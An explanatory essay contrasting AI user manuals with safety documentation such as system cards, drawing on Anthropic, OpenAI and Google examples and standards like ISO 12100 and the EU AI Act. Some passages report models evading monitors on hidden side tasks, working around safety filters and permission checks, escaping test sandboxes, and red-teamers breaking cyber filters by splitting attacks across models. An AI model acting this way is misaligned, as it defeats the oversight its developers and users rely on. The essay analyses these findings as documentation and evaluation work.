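# How safety documentation for deployed AI differs from a user manual

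## What is a user manual for an AI model, and what is safety documentation?

A company that releases an AI model to the public usually publishes two kinds of document about it. A user manual is any document meant to help someone operate the system, whether it is called a developer guide, a prompting guide or a help page. Safety documentation records where the system came from, how its maker tested it, what could go wrong, which measures limit the harm, and why the maker decided to release it. Researchers proposed the first standard forms for AI safety documentation in 2018 and 2019, and companies have not yet agreed on what to call it or what to put in it. European Union law calls its versions of the two "instructions for use" and "technical documentation", respectively.

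A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. People almost always use a model as part of a system, which also includes the screen they type into, the standing instructions its maker has given it, the filters on what goes in and out, and any search engines or databases it can reach. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. The provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, such as a hospital that uses it to summarise patient records. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a stated method and a result. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm, such as training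 the model to refuse certain requests or letting only approved customers use it.

### The documents around one model

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released its newest model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both versions use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone. Organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

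Someone who wants to use Fable 5.2 would start with the developer pages. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is a long guide to writing prompts, the instructions a person gives a model. Its advice includes specifying the output format, giving the reason behind an instruction, and putting long documents above the question. Each recent model also has its own page, and the one for Fable 5.2 covers topics such as getting the model to finish long tasks and handling its refusals. The support site has an article about the verification programme for cybersecurity customers. The menu beside Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the guide to an earlier version, also links to a usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with the models.

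Readers can learn how dangerous the model is from its system card, not from those pages. A system card reports on a model together with its safeguards and the product around it, and providers usually publish it at release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, goes through the current one. The card covers the model's training, its possible use in biological and cyber attacks, its cheating on tasks during training, its escapes from closed test environments, and tests by outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, none of which would help a developer write a better prompt. In one exercise, teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on scenarios that included one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier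 Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biological danger.

Anthropic also writes periodic risk reports, which assess the severe risks from its models and explain its ratings. The August 2026 *Risk Report* predates Fable 5.2. Its chapter on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its maker did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, including that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". Two of the claims have sub-claims, and a list of limitations and an overall rating follow. This layout is close to that of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

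Other providers divide the material similarly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, safeguards, threat modelling, and biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI keeps it on a separate website, the Deployment Safety Hub.

### The test that separates them

People read a prompting guide to learn how to get a model to work. They read a system card to learn what the model is, what its developer found when testing it, and why the developer released it. Answers to these two kinds of questions can be wrong in different ways.

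A user manual fails when its reader cannot do the task. For example, older Claude models let developers write the opening words of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling that they used to force answers into a fixed format. Newer models reject such requests with an error, and Anthropic's prompting guide has a section on what to do instead. Without that section, a developer whose program relied on prefilling would switch to a newer model, see the program stop, and find no help in the manual. Accuracy matters in a manual mostly because it helps readers do the task. Anthropic advises readers to think of Claude as "a brilliant but new employee", and nobody needs to check how accurate the comparison is as long as it helps people write better prompts.

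A safety document fails when a claim in it is false or unsupported, even if every user is content. For example, Anthropic first reported in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles for testing reasoning. It had actually trained on the public test puzzles too. The company corrected the statement in the card's change log and added that its reported scores came from a separate, semi-private set that it had not trained on. The mistake did not make any customer's program run worse. But it misinformed readers about which puzzles the model saw in training, which they need to know to judge whether a score reflects reasoning or memory.

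A claim can also be true but unsupported. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher biology threshold, but still asks what kind of higher number would have crossed it. Until Anthropic answers, an outsider cannot derive this conclusion from the test results.

The two kinds of document overlap somewhat. A false instruction usually leaves the reader of a manual stuck, so manuals need to be accurate too. A mistake in a safety document can also mislead users. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic changed the stated setting at which the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, from "max effort" to "high effort", a correction that matters to anyone choosing a setting for similar work. Safety documents also need to be clear and well organized to be useful. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and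 colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on the reporting of evaluations and lists scattered results and heavy jargon among the faults, alongside missing methods. The test identifies the failure that no other merit makes up for. An accurate manual still fails if it leaves its reader unable to use the product, while a system card that is clear, seemingly complete and popular with customers still fails if it is wrong about what the model does.

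### From datasheets to system cards

The standard forms of safety documentation appeared over a few years, and most covered more than the one before. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, an idea borrowed from electronics, according to AI Usage Cards' *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared*. Whoever assembles a dataset answers a fixed list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what uses they intended, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Later users can then judge whether the data suits their purpose. However, a datasheet covers only the data and, as Dhar and colleagues point out, gives no overall account of how a model performs across different tests.

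Margaret Mitchell and colleagues first proposed the model card, a structured summary of one model, in 2018 and published it in 2019. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) lists its original contents, including the model's version, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the data and metrics used to evaluate it, the results, ethical considerations and known limitations. The model card added measured performance and the conditions under which it was measured. The template predates today's general-purpose models, so it has gaps. It has a heading for ethical considerations, Dhar and colleagues note, but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments, and it does not prescribe how to link each tested ability to the benchmark, prompts and metric that produced the score.

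FactSheets, which Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed in 2019, cover an AI service, which may combine several models. The supplier fills one in as a declaration to customers about the service's purpose, performance, safety and fairness. AI Usage Cards traces the format to the safety data sheets that accompany chemicals. FactSheets introduced the supplier as the party accountable for the product, and IBM expected suppliers to revise them as the service changed. The drawback is that they mix questions about the model with questions about a particular deployment, such as those on monitoring or a customer's workflow, so a reader who wants evidence about the model alone has to search for it.

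The system card came later, once products contained much more than a model. Accounts of its origin differ. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the idea, based on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. AI Usage Cards cites a 2022 paper by Gursoy and Kakadiaris as one academic formulation and says that OpenAI's reports, such as the one on GPT-4, popularised the term.

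It is easier to show why the new form was needed than where it came from. According to the AI Research Center, OpenAI's GPT-5 product of August 2025 consisted of a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback versions and a router that chose among them. A card for any one of those models would not have described what a customer was talking to. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, by contrast, are the same model, so one model card could fit both. That card could be accurate and still omit the safeguards that Anthropic's decision to offer Fable to everyone depends on.

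### Mixed cases

Sorting whole documents into two piles works for most of Anthropic's pages. It works less well for certain sections within them.

The "intended use" section of a model card serves as both user manual and safety documentation. Suppose a provider writes that a model is suitable for summarising contracts in English. A law firm learns from this that the model is worth trying, as it would from a manual. An assessor reads the same words as the limit of what the provider has evidence for, and asks whether anyone tested the model on English contracts. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect adopters to use the matching section of a system card both to see whether the system fits their need and to see where inappropriate use would bring extra liability or risk. The section therefore has to be useful to buyers and supported by evidence, and a provider who wrote it only for buyers may well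 have met only the first requirement, which is easier.

A usage policy is harder to classify because it consists of rules, which can't be true or false. Customers read it to learn what the provider allows, so its purpose is that of a user manual. On its own, it is evidence of little beyond what the provider wants. It becomes material for safety documentation when the provider makes claims about it that need testing, such as that the model refuses requests the policy forbids or that the company catches customers who break it.

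Developer pages also describe known limitations. Anthropic warns in its prompting guide that Fable 5.2 sometimes writes few progress updates during long runs of tool calls, the steps in which a model searches, edits files or operates other software. It recommends asking the model for an opening line and regular updates, which is enough for most developers. The guide can be a good manual without more detail, but a bank that planned to supervise the model by reading those updates would want to know how often the problem occurs, on which tasks, and how often it persists after someone has asked the model for updates.

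The same sentence can appear in both kinds of document but serve a different purpose in each. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current model, Anthropic writes that Fable has additional "safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In a developer guide, this would be sound practical advice, because developers would know to expect refusals in these areas and not look for a fault in their own programs. In a system card, it is a claim that the safeguards work, which requires more evidence. "Prevent" is a strong word in that setting, and a reader may fairly ask how many attempts the testers made to get past the safeguards, how skilled the testers were, and how many attempts succeeded.

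A number that is acceptable in a user manual may also be inadequate in safety documentation. Anthropic supplies a sample instruction that it expects to raise the model's success at running several tool calls at once to "about 100 percent". A developer can paste it in and see whether it works. In safety documentation, the figure would be a reliability claim, which states that the system will do its task without a defined failure at a stated rate and under stated conditions. Because the figure has no trials or conditions behind it, a reader would have to treat it as unsupported.

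Titles are not much help in deciding which standard applies. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that Sidhpurwala and colleagues regard as effectively system cards. Meta's 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram aim to be readable for ordinary users and show them, among other things, their controls and personalisation choices, so they partly serve as a manual. Anthropic uses its own labels inconsistently. The change log in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that "model card" was changed to "system card" on page 13 on 6 February. An entry four days later refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card", although that document has "System Card" on its cover.

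## What does safety documentation record that a manual leaves out?

A manual can leave out nearly everything about a model's origin, its tests, its dangers and the decision to release it, and still explain how to use the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, covers all four subjects in more than 200 pages. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model under two sets of safeguards, as are their immediate successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

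### Origin

A record of origin states what data the maker trained the model on, which earlier models it used, and what it has changed since. Anthropic's 5.1 card covers training in about a page. Anthropic trained the model on a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which other models generated. It removed duplicates and filtered the material, and its web crawler does not access pages that require a login. Further training then shaped the model into an assistant with the values in Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

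The account omits the names of the datasets and of the models that generated the synthetic data. This is normal for the company. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site about the earlier Fable 5, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz found that the training section of the 5.2 card did not differ meaningfully from those of previous cards.

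The gap matters most for test scores, which can reflect memory as well as ability. Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions or solutions get into the training data. The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024 and that companies soon widely used to show how well their models could write software on their own. Each task comes from the history of a real software project, and the model has to write a change that passes new tests without breaking anything that already worked. If the project is public, its history also includes the change that human programmers eventually made, so a company that trains on public code can easily include the solution in its training data.

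On 23 February 2026 OpenAI gave up on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarises the reasons in its September 2026 page *SWE-bench Verified*: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Anyone could have found the second fault without knowing about the models, by checking the tests against correct solutions. The first depends on what data each company used to train its model. Two models could both score 80 percent even if one worked the problems out and the other partly recalled them.

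A developer choosing a coding assistant can get around contamination by trying the model on private code. People who use scores to track how capable models are becoming don't have that option. They include OpenAI, which tracks progress in autonomous programming under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Leaked coding tasks make a model look more capable than it is, and leaked questions from a safety test would make it look safer than it is.

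Switching to a new benchmark helps only for a while. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the pass rate of the leading models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI has since examined that benchmark as well. The models certainly improved, but the scores alone can't show how much of the rise came from improvement.

Outside testers run into the same difficulty. METR, a non-profit that assesses what AI models can do on their own, tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic includes the findings in the card. On one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a popular AI research and development competition, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR called the result particularly impressive but added that the models' training had plausibly been optimised for tasks of this type. METR did not settle whether it had been, even with ten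 working days of access to the model, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

Origin also includes what happens to a product after its release. The product can change while its weights, the numbers that training fixes inside a model, stay the same. Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026 after an export ban, and users complained that it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking firm found the cause within a day. The weights had not changed, but a classifier, a program that sorts requests, was passing the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. In August Anthropic changed the filters again and cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 percent, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Fable 5's biology scores from July and late August could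 therefore differ a good deal, and readers need a dated history of both the model and its filters to compare them.

### Evaluations

Anthropic's judgement on biological and chemical weapons relies on two thresholds that a bare verdict would leave out. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 and judges that it has not reached CB-2.

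The evidence on CB-1 comes mostly from automated tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In another test, the model had to design pieces of DNA that would assemble into dangerous viruses and get past DNA suppliers' screening. It met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically. Without that caveat, a reader would probably find the one-in-ten result too reassuring.

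For CB-2, Anthropic relies more on human experts. Specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third chemist gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

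A planning exercise gave less reassuring results. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best generalist team beat one expert team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

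If generalists using Mythos 5.1 can nearly match experts in plant disease, the model is supplying some expertise that used to be scarce. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely closed the gap, but it bases its verdict on four persistent weaknesses: the model rarely has original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreports the conclusions of papers it cites, and gives unhedged estimates and unworkable laboratory plans. These are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a world-leading specialist, but they are judgements about the quality of its work, and no score in the card shows whether it could.

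A normally trained model refuses many questions about weapons, so the experts mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version that wasn't trained to refuse. Anthropic suspects that this version has the four weaknesses in a somewhat stronger form. If so, the exercises understated the released model's abilities in the areas that keep it below CB-2. Anthropic writes that it also readily sees similar weaknesses in the released model, and that the possible difference between the versions modestly lowers its confidence.

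Small changes in test method can change how models rank. When Anthropic updated the software for the virology questions, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, though the company does not consider differences of this size meaningful. The product around a model can have a larger effect. In a test of plainly harmful requests in seven languages, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67 percent of the time when testers used the API, the interface for developers' programs, with no standing instructions. That was the lowest rate among the five Claude models compared. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, where the company supplies its own instructions, the rate was 99.53 percent, a hundredth of a percentage point below the best. The claude.ai rate therefore does not describe a product that a developer builds on the API without those instructions.

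Safety documentation should also record how uncertain its measurements are. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98, Opus 5 160.73 and Mythos 5 159.46. The 95 percent interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.20 to 169.00 and includes both of the other scores, so the index is weak evidence for ranking the three models by capability.

### Foreseeable dangers and safeguards

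The danger is easier to measure in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 crashes that an earlier model had found in Firefox 147 and asked it to turn them into working attacks, in a simplified setting without some of the browser's defences. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers models that help with known methods of attack but still need people to run a large operation. It says the model is getting closer to the upper tier, which covers models that could conduct operations alone and invent new methods.

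Fable 5.1 has filters to block public use of these abilities. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then checks the flagged exchanges, and the filters use both results to determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. The filters triggered throughout Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports no separate capability results for Fable 5.1.

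Anthropic has to guess at people's intentions when it decides what to block. It lets Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in source code, the form in which programmers write software, because defenders usually have access to it. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that users receive, because attackers more often work from those. This also blocks some harmless research.

Anthropic is fairly open about its filters' false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. It expects significantly fewer from Fable 5.1 than from Fable 5 at launch but more than from Opus 5, and says it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is more dangerous. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cyber filters interfered with tasks that involved no cybersecurity. As paddo points out, Anthropic disclosed this in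 a footnote to its table of benchmark results.

According to the card, Fable 5.1 refused 0 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.34 percent on claude.ai, the lowest rates of any recent Claude model. But Anthropic ran this test without the extra filters it applies in production. The figures show that the model itself seldom refuses harmless requests, but they don't show how often a paying customer will have one blocked.

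The card also reports attempts by outsiders to break the filters. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly known flaws. It never got a complete working attack from the model alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks, one of which turned out to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers split the job into innocent-looking pieces and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Four of those attempts ended in a working attack, each time because a weaker second model supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's contribution, which would make the breaks unimportant, but it gives no trial to support this.

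Two other firms had less success. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 questions, both on subjects with legitimate as well as harmful uses. Together, these results are decent evidence that the filters stop direct requests. They are weaker evidence that the filters would stop a patient attacker who divides the work among several models. A customer who had read only that the product "has cyber safeguards" could not tell that the evidence differs between these two cases.

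Most of the testing took place inside Anthropic, and outside evaluators often relied on the company. METR based its assessment mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few evaluations itself. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It also said it had not set out to check whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds, which would be unclear if its work were described only as "external testing".

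### The release decision

Before a release, someone has to decide that the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, is acceptable. Safety documentation records this decision as well as the test results and safeguards, so readers can see whether the maker knew about a weakness and accepted it or failed to notice it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with two such risks. It writes that its protections make the catastrophic risk at the CB-1 level "low, but still not negligible", and it considers breaking the cyber filters "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

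Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk depends even more on judgement. In its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, although it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low". The 5.1 card then assesses whether the new model changes this rating.

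LinuxArena tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Against the stronger monitor that Anthropic now uses, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22 percent of attempts with its written reasoning switched off and 13.9 percent with it on. The earlier Mythos Preview succeeded in 15 percent in both settings, against the weaker monitor used at the time. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was at undermining the oversight in place when it was released. That conclusion is reasonable because the new figures fall on either side of the old one, but a more cautious reader could disagree because of the 22 percent result.

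Evidence from real use is similarly mixed. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, in very rare cases, starting helper programs with the checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, always to finish the user's task. An outside partner also saw the model use a flaw in its closed test environment to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low severity. Anthropic acknowledges that by the time of the August report its staff had used Mythos 5.1 less than Mythos 5, so this evidence is somewhat weaker for the newer model.

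Because the reasons are in print, critics can accept one decision and reject another. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's marginal risk ratings "ultimately" come down to "vibes", though usually with good results. Mowshowitz accepts the biology decision on the 5.2 card and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low, but objects to a third decision, which concerns Anthropic's separate threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI research. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic explained that the model had not crossed this threshold, partly because the company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. A few days before Mowshowitz wrote, METR had estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate is so close to 2 that whether the pace has doubled may depend on how one measures it, and Anthropic withholds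 many of its own measurements as sensitive.

Safety documentation has to be updated after release because decisions change. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, its system card described new measures that made the model less useful for developing competing AI models. Unlike the other filters, Anthropic wrote, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". A developer in that field would have received worse answers with no sign of the cause, and Anthropic explained why in the card. Two days later, Anthropic noted in the change log that the passage had described the initial version of these measures. Anyone who tested the model in its first days or saved the first copy of the card needs that entry to know that their results or copy reflect the initial version.

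### One model in two sets of documents

The developer pages for Fable 5.1 explain how to use it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model accepts text and images, can take in a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once, and can write up to 128,000. It is slower than other Claude models, and its "effort" setting, which controls how much work it puts into an answer, is high by default. *Claude Fable 5*, a similar page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, covers the previous model. It is called a model card, but it contains instructions such as leaving the temperature setting, which controls randomness, at 1.0 or unset.

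The table shows where a reader would find eight facts about Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Fact | System card | Developer and product pages |
|---|---|---|
| Price | No | $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens |
| Earliest retirement date | No | 1 September 2027 |
| How recent its knowledge is | One "knowledge cutoff", June 2026 | Separate cutoffs for reliable knowledge and training data, both June 2026 |
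| Who can use Mythos 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations, through trusted access programmes | Invited customers, through Project Glasswing |
| Kinds of training data | In outline | No |
| Biological and chemical thresholds | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 | No |
| Risk of catastrophe from misalignment | Low | No |
| Outside attempts to break the cyber filters | Methods and results from three firms | No |

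The developer documentation and the system card describe two of the same facts in different words. The difference over the knowledge cutoff is harmless because all the dates agree, but the difference over access to Mythos 5.1 could mislead someone. Anthropic tells developers that the model is available "by invitation only" and to contact their account team. In the system card, Anthropic writes that vetted users get relaxed biology safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program and will soon get relaxed cyber safeguards through a similar programme. A biologist who read only the developer page might wait for an invitation instead of looking for the programme.

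Anthropic also describes the safeguards on Mythos inconsistently. In the summary of the 5.1 card, Mythos has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable. In the section on how the company ran its tests, Mythos "has no safeguards". The developer page for the previous generation, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes Mythos 5 as sharing Fable's capabilities "without the safety classifiers". A customer can learn from any of these descriptions that Mythos will refuse less, which is enough for a manual. Someone assessing the danger of a stolen Mythos account needs to know whether it has fewer safeguards or none.

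The user manual and the system card also both cover blocked requests, but for different purposes. The Fable 5 developer page has a section on refusals, fallback and billing. claudekit's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party summary of the documentation, explains that the API marks a blocked request as a "refusal" but returns a success code, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. Developers can have the system retry the request on another Claude model. For the current model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that most applications send blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, but API customers have to set this up themselves. Developers need this information to keep their programs running. The system card covers how often the filters are wrong and how hard they are to get past.

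The manual's readers also have to do more of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *Models overview* advises developers to start with Opus 5.5 for most work and move to Fable 5.2 for demanding reasoning and long tasks, or when Opus falls short in their own evaluations. That is sensible advice about quality, because developers know their own tasks best, but few of them could test whether a model helps people make weapons.

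### What other companies include

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 shares much of its outline with Anthropic's. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google instead published a short model card on the model's data, test results, intended uses and limitations, and put the detailed assessment of severe risks in a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. The model card therefore leaves out most of the evidence on dangerous capabilities. All three companies describe the training data in general terms, report benchmark results, and assess severe misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

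Other parts of the 5.1 card seem to reflect Anthropic's own practices. A chapter of more than 25 pages on model welfare covers how the model rates its circumstances, what it prefers, and how often it expresses distress. Another section contains Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Neither is standard in the field, and a provider could omit both and still fully cover the model's origin, evaluations, dangers and release decision.

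## Could a good manual with clear warnings do the whole job?

Someone who wants an AI model to summarise contracts has no use for most of a system card. Providers could perhaps skip the card and write a better manual instead, with a plain warning wherever something might go wrong.

### The case for a manual alone

The user decides what to ask the model, which files and tools to give it, and what to do with the answer. No provider can foresee all of that, and the user usually knows more about the task than the provider does. For example, a lawyer can judge a contract summary better than the company that trained the model.

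Warnings also take little work. A provider can add one to a developer page in an afternoon, whereas one outside firm spent days trying to break the cyber filters on Fable 5.1. A warning doesn't hinder people who don't need it, while filters block some harmless work.

Adults also take known risks every day, and most people think they should be free to. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers on 13 October 2026 that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The customer chooses whether to hand over the details, the danger can be explained in one sentence, and the money at risk is mostly the customer's. If every risk from AI were like this, a good manual might well be enough.

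### How often people read manuals

An adult can make an informed choice only after taking in the information. *Life is too short to RTFM* (Blackler, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) found that most people did not read the manuals for ordinary domestic and personal products. The research included questionnaires given to 170 people over seven years and two six-month studies, based on diaries and interviews, with 15 participants in total. Younger people used manuals less than middle-aged and older people did, and more educated people read them less than others. *Product documentation*, a blog post about the research by the software company Helppier, says people read manuals 25 percent of the time.

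*If no one reads the manual, that's okay* (2009), a post on the technical writer's blog I'd Rather Be Writing, cites an older survey by Gadget Helpline, a commercial helpline, in which 64 percent of men and 24 percent of women had not read the manual before calling. This sample probably makes manuals look worse than they are, because people who solved their problem by reading the manual had no reason to call. Blackler and colleagues found men more likely than women to read manuals, so it is not settled that men read them less.

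None of these people were using AI models. Developers may read documentation more carefully, since they can hardly write a program for a model without looking up how to call it. But anyone can use a chatbot by just typing, and its users probably don't study the help pages more carefully than people study the manual for a new camera. The finding about education also counts against expecting doctors and lawyers to be exceptions.

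A provider could move the warning from the manual to the screen. Johner Institute's *Risk minimization*, a guide for makers of medical devices, gives the example of a pop-up warning that two prescribed medicines reinforce each other. A doctor will probably see it at the right moment, but the patient is safer only if the doctor then changes the prescription instead of dismissing the warning. Someone has to find out how often doctors change the prescription.

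### Design first, information last

Safety engineers ranked warnings below safer design and guards long before AI models were on sale. The international standard for machinery safety, ISO 12100, gives designers three kinds of protective measure in order of priority, which Keyence's *3-step Method* lists as inherently safe design, safeguarding, and information for use. If a press could crush a hand, the designer should first try to make the gap too narrow for a hand to enter. If the press can't work that way, the designer adds a guard that stops the machine when someone opens it. The warning label and the page in the manual cover whatever danger remains.

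ISO (2003) explained this order in a predecessor of the current standard. Safety built into the machine is likely to last, but experience has shown that even good safeguards can fail or people can get around them, and "information for use may not be followed". ISO's draft revision keeps the three steps.

ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, uses the same order. Information comes last because it depends most on what other people do. It still counts as a way of reducing risk, and the Johner Institute corrects manufacturers who believe otherwise.

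The EU's AI Act follows this order for "high-risk" systems, its term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, the provider must then add measures to mitigate and control the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information the Act requires and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable. The provider must also consider how much knowledge and training it can expect its deployers to have, so a warning that is good enough for a hospital's physicists may not be for a small recruitment agency. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed the main duties for standalone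 high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

The words "technically feasible" matter a great deal for language models. A machine designer can often remove a hazard and keep the machine useful, but it is harder to remove a model's ability to find flaws in software, because attackers and defenders both use it. Providers therefore rely heavily on filters and restricted access, which belong to the second step, and on usage policies and help pages, which belong to the third. In ISO's experience, these steps are more likely to fail than the first.

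The order also affects how much work a warning requires. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that a manufacturer must verify that each protective measure is in place and works. The manufacturer records the results in a risk management file and then estimates the remaining risk again. BSI counts warnings about high voltage or reusing single-use devices among these measures, which can also include user training. So "Do not reuse" is easy to print, but the manufacturer also needs evidence that nurses who read it stop reusing the device.

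That evidence doesn't belong in the manual, because a nurse doesn't need it and it would make the instruction harder to find. The same is true of a chatbot whose help page tells users to check important answers. If the provider counts that advice as protection, it is claiming that enough users check and that they catch enough of the errors. Either claim could be false, so the provider has to argue for both in a separate document. Even a provider that wanted to rely entirely on its manual would need safety documentation to show that the manual was enough.

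### Foreseeable misuse

Users control how they use a system, but providers can predict much of what users will do. In the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 3* defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that does not accord with a system's intended purpose "but which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition doesn't require bad intent. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applications, and it tells recruiters to read each application themselves. Some busy recruiters will accept the ranking without reading the applications, which is misuse the company should have foreseen.

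The provider sets the intended purpose through the instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A company that advertises a chatbot as a substitute for a doctor therefore can't rely on a line in the manual that rules out medical use. An earlier draft from the European Parliament, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined misuse by reference to the purpose "as indicated in instructions for use". That wording would have made the manual more important in deciding what counts as misuse.

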